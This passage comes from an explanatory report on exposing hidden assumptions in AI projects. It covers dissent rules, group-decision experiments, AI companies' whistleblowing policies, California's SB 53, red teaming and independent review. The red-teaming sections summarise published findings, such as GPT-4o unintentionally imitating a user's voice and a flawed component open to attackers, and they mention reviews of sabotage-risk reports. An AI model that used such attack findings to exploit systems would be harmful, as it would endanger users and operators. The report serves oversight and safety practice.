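4. If the group goes ahead anyway, the nurse writes a minority opinion for the record. It names a result that would support the objection, such as more than ten same-day cases in the first 1,000 messages.
5. A named person must answer the objection by a fixed date. The doctor has two weeks to get the plan changed, arrange a test or explain in writing why the nurse is wrong.
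6. If the answer is poor or never comes, the nurse can go past their line manager to someone whose job doesn't depend on the project.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private judgments | People adjusting their views to match the first speaker's | A quarter of an hour each, and some attachment to what they wrote |
| Anonymous estimates | Deference to rank | Nobody can ask the person behind a number to explain it |
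| Juniors first | The director's opinion ending the discussion | The people with least protection take the first risk |
| Recorded minority opinion | A divided decision looking unanimous a year later | Some people won't object on the record, and others will object only to protect themselves |
| Named respondent | A polite hearing that leads to nothing | Staff time, some of it spent on weak objections |
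| Route past the manager | A manager burying doubts about their own project | The recipient may not understand the technology, and the manager may feel betrayed |

The second and third rules conflict, since one keeps the nurse anonymous and the other has the nurse speak. In a group of five, the others would probably have guessed who wrote 40. Anonymous estimates are more useful in a larger group, or when the facilitator needs to know that people disagree before asking anyone to defend an estimate.

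The fifth rule is probably the easiest to neglect. Gerber's war planners had nothing like it. Banks have a related requirement, called "effective challenge", that the people who criticise a model have enough standing to get it changed.

### What disagreement does for a group

Psychologists study situations like the night nurse's, where one person knows something the others don't, using problems called hidden profiles. Waddell and colleagues used this type of problem to test devil's advocates. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, describe the first such experiment, by Stasser and Titus in 1985. In it, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, compared with 18 per cent when the information was spread among the members.

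Stasser and Titus also expected groups that started out disagreeing to do better, but only 12 per cent of the groups meant to start out disagreeing succeeded, compared with 24 per cent of those meant to start out agreeing. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues thought the experiment had hardly tested the idea. Stasser and Titus had tried to create disagreement by handing out conflicting information, but at most 15 of their 57 groups ended up with the intended preferences.

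The 2006 experiment therefore measured people's preferences first. Students read about four candidates for a job as an airline pilot and privately chose one. The researchers then put them into groups of three according to their choices. Each candidate had ten attributes, but each student saw only six of them:

| Candidate | All ten attributes | What each student saw |
|---|---|---|
| C, the best | 7 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
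| A, B and D | 4 good, 6 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

Everyone in a group knew all three of candidate C's faults, but six of C's seven strengths were each known to only one member. For the other candidates, everyone knew the strengths, and the faults were split among the members. In trials beforehand, 87 per cent of students given all the information chose C, compared with 11 per cent of those given one member's share.

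The groups talked without their information sheets and had to agree on a candidate. The researchers analysed 135 groups:

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one person preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

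In the second row, disagreement helped even though everybody was wrong, but the evidence for that difference is only moderate (p = 0.044). The evidence that groups did better still when someone preferred C is much stronger (p = 0.001), and that person had no more information than anyone else. Groups in which one person disagreed with the other two did as well as groups in which all three disagreed. Nemeth similarly told Schlitz that a single challenger frees others from the majority even when the challenger is mistaken.

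Disagreement seems to help by making people share more information. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71 per cent of the available information, compared with 54 per cent in groups that agreed. One unanimous group mentioned none of it; its members stated their preferences, saw that they matched and ended the discussion. But telling a team to talk for longer may not be enough, because Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which more intense discussion alone didn't significantly improve decisions.

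The experiment is a limited guide to hidden assumptions. The researchers told students that each member had unique information and that one candidate was clearly best, but a development team gets no such notice. They also couldn't assign preferences at random, so students who preferred C from the start may have differed from the rest in other ways. And in 46 groups, members disagreed but none of them preferred C at the start, and 34 of those groups still chose wrongly.

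The result also shows a weakness in the first rule. Everyone in the 28 unanimous groups had written down a private choice before meeting, and 26 of those groups still failed. Collecting private judgments only reveals disagreement that already exists, which is why people record facts as well as a choice on the clinic's form. If all five people had favoured the plan, the nurse might still have written down what patients put in their second messages. A manager who collects the forms early can also invite someone who disagrees.

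### When a language model speaks for the junior

In the pilot experiment, no member had power over another. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied groups in which disagreeing might cost someone money. They divided 96 people in Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors", who controlled a bonus, and one "junior", the same roles as in the earlier GPT-4o experiment. The seniors' instructions favoured a safe choice, and the junior's instructions favoured a bold one.

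Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted its own counterarguments, as before. In the other half, the junior could also send it private objections, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this feature, so they couldn't tell that any of the model's objections came from a person. The juniors rated the discussions on seven-point scales:

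| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

With the counterarguments alone, juniors felt more satisfied and less marginalised, but no safer. The researchers had designed the private channel to protect juniors, but it made them feel less safe than having no AI at all. They also felt they had less influence.

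Interviews suggest why. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Juniors had to watch colleagues ignore an argument that the juniors had written but could no longer claim as their own. They also had to follow the discussion while writing private messages, then wait for the model's next turn. One junior said the paraphrase was too formal.

Juniors with the private channel typed about 709 characters on average, compared with 578 without AI, though the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80 per cent of the time, but a company that judged the channel by how much people wrote might have called it a success.

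Only 12 juniors used each version, and the tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether either version improved decisions. The harm may have come more from the AI label than from anonymity. Seniors might have taken the same objection more seriously if a human facilitator had read it out. Still, the result is a good reason not to introduce an anonymous channel without the fifth rule. Lee and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, making everyone reply briefly to each counterargument before a vote, and letting juniors edit the paraphrase and choose when the model posts it.

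### How AI developers receive concerns

A team can follow the first five rules by itself, but the sixth depends on the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked five developers, including Google DeepMind, about their policies for staff who want to report a problem. OpenAI had published its policy. Anthropic and xAI had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

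OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after a dispute. In June 2024, insiders at AI companies called for better protection for whistleblowers, and OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A month later, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for companies to publish their policies, says OpenAI published its own after revelations about its non-disparagement clauses, which stop people from criticising a company.

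OpenAI (2026) revised its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January, and staff may now go to an outside authority without telling the company first. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Anthropic has since published a policy too. The March 2026 entry in Anthropic's change log describes more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets out who must receive reports.

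| | OpenAI's process for safety concerns | Anthropic's process for breaches of its framework |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | Possible failures to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives it | The Compliance team, directly or through an anonymous line | A choice of recipients, including the officer responsible for the policy and an executive who doesn't report to that officer |
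| How it reaches the board | Compliance can pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee | The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of confirmed breaches that pose a material safety risk |
| What happens next | Compliance reviews it with experts and says when the review is over | Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct confirmed breaches and document its findings |

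Anthropic handles conflicts of interest better, because a report about the responsible officer must go to at least one board member. But a hidden assumption often breaks no rule. Someone who suspected in January 2026 that Anthropic's test machines were online might not have known of any commitment this breached. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels, an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety concerns. The forum sounds like the natural place to raise such a suspicion.

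OpenAI's definition would cover the doubt, since its examples include gaps in red-teaming and launch processes. But Compliance asks whether the right people made the decision "based on sufficient information", and OpenAI says this isn't a formal investigation. If those people all believed that the network was sealed, a reviewer could find the process satisfactory and leave the false assumption in place. OpenAI also aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns.

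Anthropic's procedure for Risk Reports, the documents in which it assesses the dangers of its models, includes something closer to a recorded minority opinion. Staff check a draft for weak methods and missing evidence. Their criticism goes with the report to the chief executive and the responsible officer, and after approval to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The procedure doesn't require anyone to answer each criticism. Until July, the company had to show the fully unredacted report to everyone with regular clearance, but now the minimum is 200 employees. Anthropic reasonably cites the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth, but under the new rule the only person able to spot a false premise might never read the report.

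### Whistleblower duties in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required part of this since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Mayer Brown, 2025). Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Developers can't stop covered employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, and can't punish them for doing so. They must also tell these employees about their rights. The section of the Labor Code that FindLaw reproduces requires a large developer to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and to give the person who made a report monthly updates. The developer's officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries of the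 reports and responses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee who successfully sues can recover attorney's fees.

The monthly update is a weak form of the fifth rule. The company has to say what it is doing about a concern, but it might meet that duty by writing "We are still looking into this" every month without ever answering the concern.

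The Act also limits who is protected. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment that removed contractors from whistleblower protection, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late changes narrowed eligibility. The protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (Institute for Law & AI) finds that all employees can most likely use the anonymous channel to report a violation of the law, but only this smaller group can use it to report catastrophic risks.

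These limits matter for hidden assumptions because the person who knows the decisive fact may have no safety role. A network engineer might fall outside the group, and a contractor who built the test environment would too. OpenAI's own policy is wider and covers interns, agents and contract workers. The legal threshold is also high for someone who has only a doubt. Thinking that nobody checked a connection is a good reason to check it, but it may not be evidence of a specific and substantial danger.

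California is still working out how to apply the Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes choices that were still open in November, a year after the Act passed. On 18 November the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Much will depend on whether officials can understand the reports they receive. The attorney general's office, which takes reports from whistleblowers, had said it was hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

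### Delay, anonymity and silence

Managers who worry that dissent slows work are right. In the pilot experiment, groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, while unanimous groups talked for about 15. For three people, the difference adds up to roughly half an hour of staff time, which is worth spending on a decision about patients' messages but not on one about the colour of a button.

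Answering an objection can take much longer than hearing it, and if every objection stopped a project for two weeks, a determined critic could keep it from ever finishing. Teams can apply all six rules only to load-bearing assumptions and decisions that are hard to reverse. In other cases, work can continue while someone prepares the reply. The dissenter is entitled to an answer but has no veto. OpenAI similarly tells staff that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong.

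Anonymity raises a different problem, because a person who can't be identified can make careless or malicious claims without facing consequences. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that anonymity often fails in small groups, where an unusual opinion reveals who holds it. A company can reduce the risk of careless or malicious claims with a system like OpenAI's Integrity Line, which lets Compliance ask an anonymous reporter questions.

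The objection to anonymity is stronger for accusations than for assumptions. An investigator who hears that a manager falsified a test needs to know how the accuser found out. But an engineer can check a claim like "The test network has an internet connection" without knowing who wrote it. Accountability then rests mainly with the person who has to answer the claim. Anonymous dissenters still get no credit for being right, which seems to have bothered the juniors in Korea, so a company could let them identify themselves later.

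A lack of reports is hard to interpret, because employees may agree with the company, be afraid to speak up, or never have heard of the reporting channel. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. As a campaigning group, it has a reason to emphasise this, but a company can easily check whether it is true of its own staff.

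Before a major decision, a company could ask each participant to choose between "I agree", "I object" and "I don't know enough to say", instead of treating silence as consent. The third answer shows how many people have gone along with a judgment they can't assess. The company can also send a test concern through its channel for raising concerns and time the reply, or ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they kept a serious doubt to themselves in the past six months. If 30 of 200 people say they did and the channel has received nothing, the company can't take the lack of reports as agreement.

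An empty channel can also be a good sign if people settle their disagreements in ordinary meetings, as OpenAI prefers for safety concerns. The minutes should then contain objections and replies, which an auditor can sample. If the minutes record no objections either, the survey becomes more important.

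## Using red teams to test the premises of a design

An anonymous survey can only collect doubts that staff already have. Looking for a weak premise that nobody has thought of is a job for a red team. A devil's advocate does similar work alone, usually for one meeting, while a red team has several members, weeks to work and permission to run tests.

### Two jobs with the same name

When an AI company says it has red-teamed a model, it usually means that people or programs tried to make the model produce something harmful. For the clinic that wants its AI system to answer non-urgent messages without a nurse, this kind of red team would write thousands of messages and record every dangerous reply. A red team testing assumptions would read the clinic's plan and ask what reason there is to believe that a patient's first message is enough to judge urgency. A patient who mentions the worst symptom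 only in a second message could be left waiting until morning, even if every reply the system gave was safe.

The British *Red Teaming Handbook* distinguishes a red team, which subjects an organisation's plans and assumptions to "rigorous analysis and challenge", from a red cell, which takes on the viewpoint of an adversary or an important stakeholder. Gerber makes a similar distinction between red teaming and wargaming, since a plan can do well in a war game and still depend on a false belief about an ally's army. By the handbook's definitions, much of what AI companies call red teaming is the work of a red cell.

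The "red" in "red team" comes from a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy, according to Majumdar and colleagues. American planners later used red for the Soviet Union. After the planning failures of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army opened a school to teach officers to challenge their own side's assumptions. FAS's *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* describes a 2016 recommendation by the Joint Chiefs of Staff that independent experts critique operations during planning. The Army closed the school in 2021. Gerber says many commands kept the cells that imitate enemies but disbanded the teams that questioned the command's own reasoning. Army doctrine still tells planners to use red-team functions, according to *Maximize Your Returns*.

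In AI, the definition of red teaming narrowed within about three years. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) described a structured effort to find flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system". A year later, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) described professionals who look at a system as an adversary would, to find exploitable weaknesses. The definition in the 2023 American executive order, as quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), mentioned only flaws in "an AI system". The narrowing is partly a change of emphasis, because the 2020 definition also expected red teams to think like attackers. But a team working from the 2023 wording has no obvious reason to examine the design document.

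Red teams can expose false assumptions in a design while looking for ways to attack it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team found an outdated component in a video-processing service that could have let an attacker reach internal resources. The developers had presumably assumed the component was safe. Attacks can also support an assumption. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, and when the team tested them in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, their refusals carried over surprisingly well. This is evidence that English safety training also works in those languages, as users who speak them need it to, but not yet that it works in languages with much less training text.

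### Criticism of the narrower job

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the best-known criticism of red teaming, examined six public exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude, along with 104 research papers. It found no agreement on what red teaming was, who should do it or what a team should report. Some testers with limited time kept returning to whichever harms were easiest to produce. All six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led a developer to withhold its model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether anyone had fixed the problems. The paper concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little to make anyone safer.

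They could study only what companies had disclosed, and a company that fixes a problem and then releases its model hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The six exercises also date from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show what developers do with test results now.

Since then, developers have published more about their methods. Ahmad and colleagues explain how OpenAI chooses outside testers, decides which version of a model they see and turns their findings into repeatable tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues published the format in which Microsoft records its findings, drawn from more than 80 operations. These accounts partly answer the complaint that red teaming has no structure, but they do less to address follow-up. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to deal with them. Ahmad and colleagues say that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way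 to hold people accountable for the risks it finds.

Some of Microsoft's eight lessons would also help a team looking for assumptions. Its testers begin with a possible harm and work backwards, because the same model may be harmless as a writing assistant and dangerous when it summarises patients' records. They imitate ordinary users as well as attackers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when someone triggers it by accident. The researchers also warn that standard safety tests measure only kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. These lessons are one company's reflections on its own work, and nobody compared the approach with another.

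Majumdar and colleagues want a much wider change that would return red teaming to its origins as an exercise in critical thinking. They propose "micro-level" red teaming of the model and "macro-level" red teaming of the whole system over seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The hospital algorithm that used cost to represent need supports their case, since a red team that attacked only the finished model's forecasts would not have questioned that choice.

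But Majumdar and colleagues offer an argument and a framework without testing either. They concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI and that companies would have to reorganise to use their framework. The proposal may also be too broad, since a red team responsible for everything from the first idea to the destruction of old data may do none of it well. It would be more realistic to give the team one decision to examine and let it question whatever that decision depends on.

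### Setting up a red team for assumptions

The organisation should begin with a one-page charter. Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, such as who is on the team and who must act on its report. Most of their questions concern a finished model, but they adapt easily to a plan. The clinic's charter might look like this:

| Item | The clinic's entry |
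|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the system may answer non-urgent messages without a nurse from 1 June |
| Scope | Anything the decision depends on, including whether to automate replies at all |
| Authority | The team reports to the chair of the clinic's board and may interview anyone on the project |
| Members | A nurse from another clinic, an engineer who didn't build the system, and two patients |
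| Access | The design documents, the assumption register and the raw results of any trial |
| Timing | Two weeks in March, before the clinic signs a contract with its supplier |
| Findings | Each assumption the team tested, whether it held, and the evidence |
| Response | A named person answers each finding in writing within ten working days |

The reporting line matters because the project's manager may soften a red team's report before passing it to senior leaders. NWDC's *Maritime Commander's Red Team Handbook* (2019), written for the US Navy, blames gatekeepers and cautious hierarchies for the poor advice that commanders receive. Britain's Ministry of Defence has an office that gives independent advice directly to the defence secretary, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023). A red team needs similar direct access to the decision-maker, but not the power to veto the decision.

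Gerber would make the response compulsory too. She wants commanders to receive every red team's findings, and planners to record their reasons for rejecting any finding. She bases this on a 2015 directive that requires American intelligence analysts to identify the core assumptions in their reports, present credible alternatives and explain why they rejected them.

The red team should start while the design is still easy to change. For a large project, that may mean a one-day review when the proposal fits on a page and a longer one when there is a full draft. In the first review, the team can ask what the system must never do and whether another nurse would solve the problem without it. In the second, it can ask whether the nurse who can overrule the system will have time to do so, and which people are missing from the message data because they always phone. Gerber recommends repeating the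 check whenever planners update a plan.

Members should start the review by reading the documents separately and listing what the documents take for granted. They should do this before talking to the builders, because a good explanation can make a premise seem so natural that nobody writes it down. They then compare their lists with the register, pick out the missing or untested assumptions that the design depends on, and look for the easiest way to test each one. To test the assumption about first messages, the clinic could take 200 old conversations that began harmlessly and count how many later became urgent.

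The builders will be more helpful if they don't feel graded by the red team. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan's warning that people may share less about possible weaknesses when they treat red teaming as an audit. The charter can therefore state that the findings concern the plan and that nobody will use them in a performance review.

### From a failed output back to its assumption

A team that attacks a finished model can also find false assumptions if it investigates what the designers must have believed. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o, red teamers held spoken conversations with the model. Ahmad and colleagues report that it sometimes replied, without anyone intending it, in a voice like the user's, although it was supposed to keep to preset voices. OpenAI used the red teamers' data to develop safeguards and tests that detect a departure from the preset voice. Ahmad and colleagues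 don't say what the designers had assumed, so this reconstruction is a guess:

1. The model answered in a voice like the user's.
2. It could therefore produce voices other than the preset ones, including a voice it had just heard.
3. The design needed this to be true: "Once the model has a preset voice, it will keep that voice whatever it hears."
4. Any claim that the product couldn't impersonate people, because it offered only preset voices, depended on that sentence.

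The difficulty is knowing where to stop. "The model won't copy the user's voice" only restates the failure. "AI models are predictable" is so general that no single test could settle it. The third step is about right, because a designer could have relied on that sentence, a tester could have checked it in an afternoon, and its failure affects the design. The finding could then look like this:

| Field | Entry |
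|---|---|
| Failure | The model answered in a voice like the user's |
| Who might encounter it | Anyone having an ordinary conversation |
| False assumption | Once the model has a preset voice, it will keep that voice whatever it hears |
| What relied on it | The claim that preset voices prevent impersonation |
| Where else it might fail | The model could pick up the user's accent, or the voice of someone talking in the background |
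| Evidence | The recordings, and the number of conversations tested |
| Response | A named designer, with a date |

The fifth row is the main reason for the extra work. A team that records the assumption as well as the failure will think of accents and background speakers in addition to testing for copied voices.

Published formats for recording red-team findings don't include the design assumption behind a failure. OpenAI's testers typically record the prompt and the output, the type of problem, its severity and some notes. Microsoft's format covers the system, the person the tester is imitating, the method, the weakness and the impact. In one case, Microsoft's team asked an image generator for pictures of people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. They recorded the weakness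 as "Model bias", which may be accurate but is little help to a designer deciding what to change. A more useful entry would be "We assumed that users who don't mention gender don't mind how the model fills it in." That suggests possible changes, such as varying gender across the pictures or asking the user.

### What red teamers say about their work

A company that wants to release a product may not give its red team this much freedom. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did, or worked closely with, red teaming for generative AI. They included company employees, outside contractors, university researchers and a product manager, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Some of the study's counts cover only 15 of them.

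Red teaming usually came last. In 11 cases it began after developers had built the software, and in four it took place just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean expensive rework and a missed launch date. One red teamer said his team found it could pause the sensors behind an AI weather-prediction system, an architectural flaw that the defending engineers could not repair. Leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the defenders. Another interviewee's boss hinted by the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win.

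Other teams had little room to challenge anything. One expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. At a social media company, four people divided a list of keywords among themselves and discussed only those words. Whoever writes such a list has already decided what counts as harm, so the testers can't discover that the decision was wrong. An employee of an e-commerce company said the company wouldn't be the least compliant on AI safety but would aim to be "the second least". A company with that aim has no reason to look for assumptions its regulator hasn't asked about.

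Many of the testers also had little standing. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Few people in those positions would be confident enough to tell senior engineers that their architecture rests on a mistake.

Ren and colleagues recruited interviewees through social networks and personal recommendations, and people with frustrating experiences may have been more willing to take part. Keyword lists may also be more common in China than elsewhere because of its rules on online content. The study therefore can't establish how often companies restrict their red teams. But companies outside China also face pressure to protect finished work, and any company that schedules its red team for the week before a launch should expect some of it. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development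 and more research with users. Both ideas are sensible, though the study didn't test either.

A charter can help a little if someone senior to the project's manager signs it. It could also require the team to record any order to stop testing, who gave it, and why. The chair of the clinic's board would then at least know which assumption the team couldn't check.

### Insiders, outsiders and automated testers

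Employees from another project know things that no document mentions, such as which alarms everyone ignores. They can find assumptions about how the organisation works, but they tend to share its beliefs about its customers and engineers. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that knowing how developers had trained a model made red teamers less creative, because they attacked where the developers expected them to. Another interviewee's manager told testers not to bother with published methods, assuming the engineers would already have fixed those weaknesses, although the red team was the obvious group to check that assumption.

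Outsiders are less likely to share those beliefs, and have less to lose by recommending that a project stop. Feffer and colleagues point out that insiders have interests that discourage such a recommendation, while outsiders often lack the power to make anyone listen. Outsiders can have interests too, since early access to a model may give testers an advantage in their own research or business, as Ahmad and colleagues note.

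An outside specialist is also a poor substitute for a user. One company in the interview study asked psychologists to help with an AI therapy product. Their questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, and long ones could make people anxious. The psychologists knew the questionnaires but hadn't seen how people react when an AI asks the questions. The company then shortened the questionnaires, which created a new assumption that the short versions still measure the same thing.

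Automated testing is best for assumptions about how a model behaves over a large number of inputs. An assumption such as "the system never tells a patient with chest pain to wait" might hold for 50 messages written by hand and fail once in 2,000. Microsoft uses a program called PyRIT to generate and score variations on this scale, so its team can also estimate how often a failure occurs. In the interview study, 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them, and some called them inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the complaint about accuracy may be out of date.

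An automated tester's findings depend on the information it has access to. A program that only exchanges messages with a clinic's alert system can't discover that nobody is on duty to read the alerts. A current language model can also read the design documents and the staff rota, and might notice that the design calls for a nurse at night but none is on the rota. But it may treat a false statement in those documents as true.

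| Tester | An assumption this tester could expose | An assumption this tester might share |
|---|---|---|
| Employee from another project | "The data team has checked the labels" | "Patients want faster replies above all" |
| Outside doctor | "Chest pain is the main symptom to look for" | "Patients answer a machine as they answer a doctor" |
| Patient | "People put the most important symptom first" | "Somebody reads every message in the end" |
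| Program that sees only the finished system | "Spelling mistakes don't change the advice" | "The test messages resemble real ones" |
| Language model that reads the plans | "A nurse is available whenever the system needs one" | "Staff follow the written procedure" |

A small organisation can't afford all five. Ahmad and colleagues admit that even OpenAI's form of red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that organisations with fewer resources may struggle to use it at scale. The clinic could start with an employee from another project, a patient and a language model, which would take a few days of staff time. It could then pay for an outside doctor only if the decision depends on a medical question that the first three can't settle.

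## Bringing in independent experts

If the clinic's decision depends on a medical question, it will need an outside doctor. Independent reviewers mostly read, ask questions and check, while a red team mostly attacks. A review can easily miss a hidden assumption. If the clinic asks the doctor to confirm that the system's replies are medically accurate, the doctor can read and approve 500 replies without learning that patients often don't mention their worst symptom until a second message.

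### The terms of a review

The clinic should ask the reviewer about the decision, for example, "What must be true for patients to be safe when no nurse reads these messages, and which of those things has nobody shown to be true?" The terms should also allow the reviewer to say that the clinic has asked the wrong question.

Which experts are qualified depends on the load-bearing assumptions. An emergency doctor can judge which symptoms are urgent but may know little about how a night nurse handles alerts, so the clinic may need two reviewers. Someone other than the project's manager should choose them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can request an outside review of the company's risk report. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

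The clinic should set the fee in advance, pay it regardless of what the reviewer finds, and avoid promising the reviewer later work. The reviewer should disclose any payments, past jobs, investments, and friendships with people on the project.

Which assumptions a reviewer can check depends on the access they are given. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. A reviewer who receives only the developer's report can find gaps in its reasoning but will struggle to discover that one of its facts is false. To check a claim that the test network has no internet connection, for example, a reviewer would need the network logs. If the clinic buys its system from a supplier, it should put the reviewer's access into the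 contract before signing, because the supplier has little reason to grant it afterwards.

Preparing for a reviewer can also expose a mistake. While assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic found the batch of transcripts that its first search had missed, and with it the fourth incident.

Like a red team, the reviewer should start early, and also needs time to review any revisions. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and then the 3 March revision. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them, so readers can see how its assessment changed as Anthropic revised the report.

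Publication terms range from a complete veto for the developer to complete freedom for the reviewer. A veto makes published reviews hard to interpret, because readers can't know how many unfavourable ones the developer has suppressed. But developers have legitimate secrets, such as security details that would help an attacker. A reasonable compromise lets the developer remove confidential facts, and lets the reviewer disclose that facts were removed and whether any finding depended on them.

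The developer should then answer each finding in writing, as it would a red team's, and the reviewer should have a chance to comment on the answer. In May 2026, METR followed a similar procedure with Anthropic's February argument about automated R&D, the use of AI to do AI research. It published its original review and an updated one, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make. METR still thought that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which shows that a developer can reply and revise without solving the problem.

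### Effective challenge

The staff who build a model are poorly placed to criticise it, a problem American banks faced before AI companies did. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another regulator issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the regulators defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. They said it depends on incentives, competence and influence.

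| Condition | What it means | How the clinic could fail to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | The reviewer has reason to look for faults and nothing to gain from approval | It hires a doctor who hopes to advise the supplier |
| Competence | The reviewer knows enough to recognise a fault | It hires a surgeon who has never judged urgency from a written message |
| Influence | The reviewer can get the fault corrected | It sends the findings to the project's manager, who files them |

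According to the guidance, which the FDIC (2024), another bank regulator, also adopted, reviewers have stronger incentives to criticise when they are separate from the developers, are paid suitably and work in a culture that welcomes criticism. Their influence comes from formal authority, standing within the organisation and the support of senior managers. Outsiders often lack that influence, so the written reply is especially important in an outside review.

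SR 11-7 allowed developers to do some of the checking themselves if an independent person reviewed their work and did more checks where necessary. It also called for banks to agree a clear written scope of work with any outsiders they hired. The regulators judged the quality of the process partly by what the bank did about the problems reviewers found.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, according to the cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but words the conditions differently. Reviewers now need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence" to bring about change. Requiring independence is slightly weaker than requiring incentives, because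 a reviewer can be independent of a model's developers and still have no particular reason to look hard for its faults.

The regulators used to expect a bank to review each model at least once a year, but the timing now depends on the model and its use. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They excluded generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving", though they still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such systems. The guidance therefore wouldn't apply to a language model even if a bank used it, but an AI developer can still borrow the idea of effective challenge.

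### Taking a safety case apart

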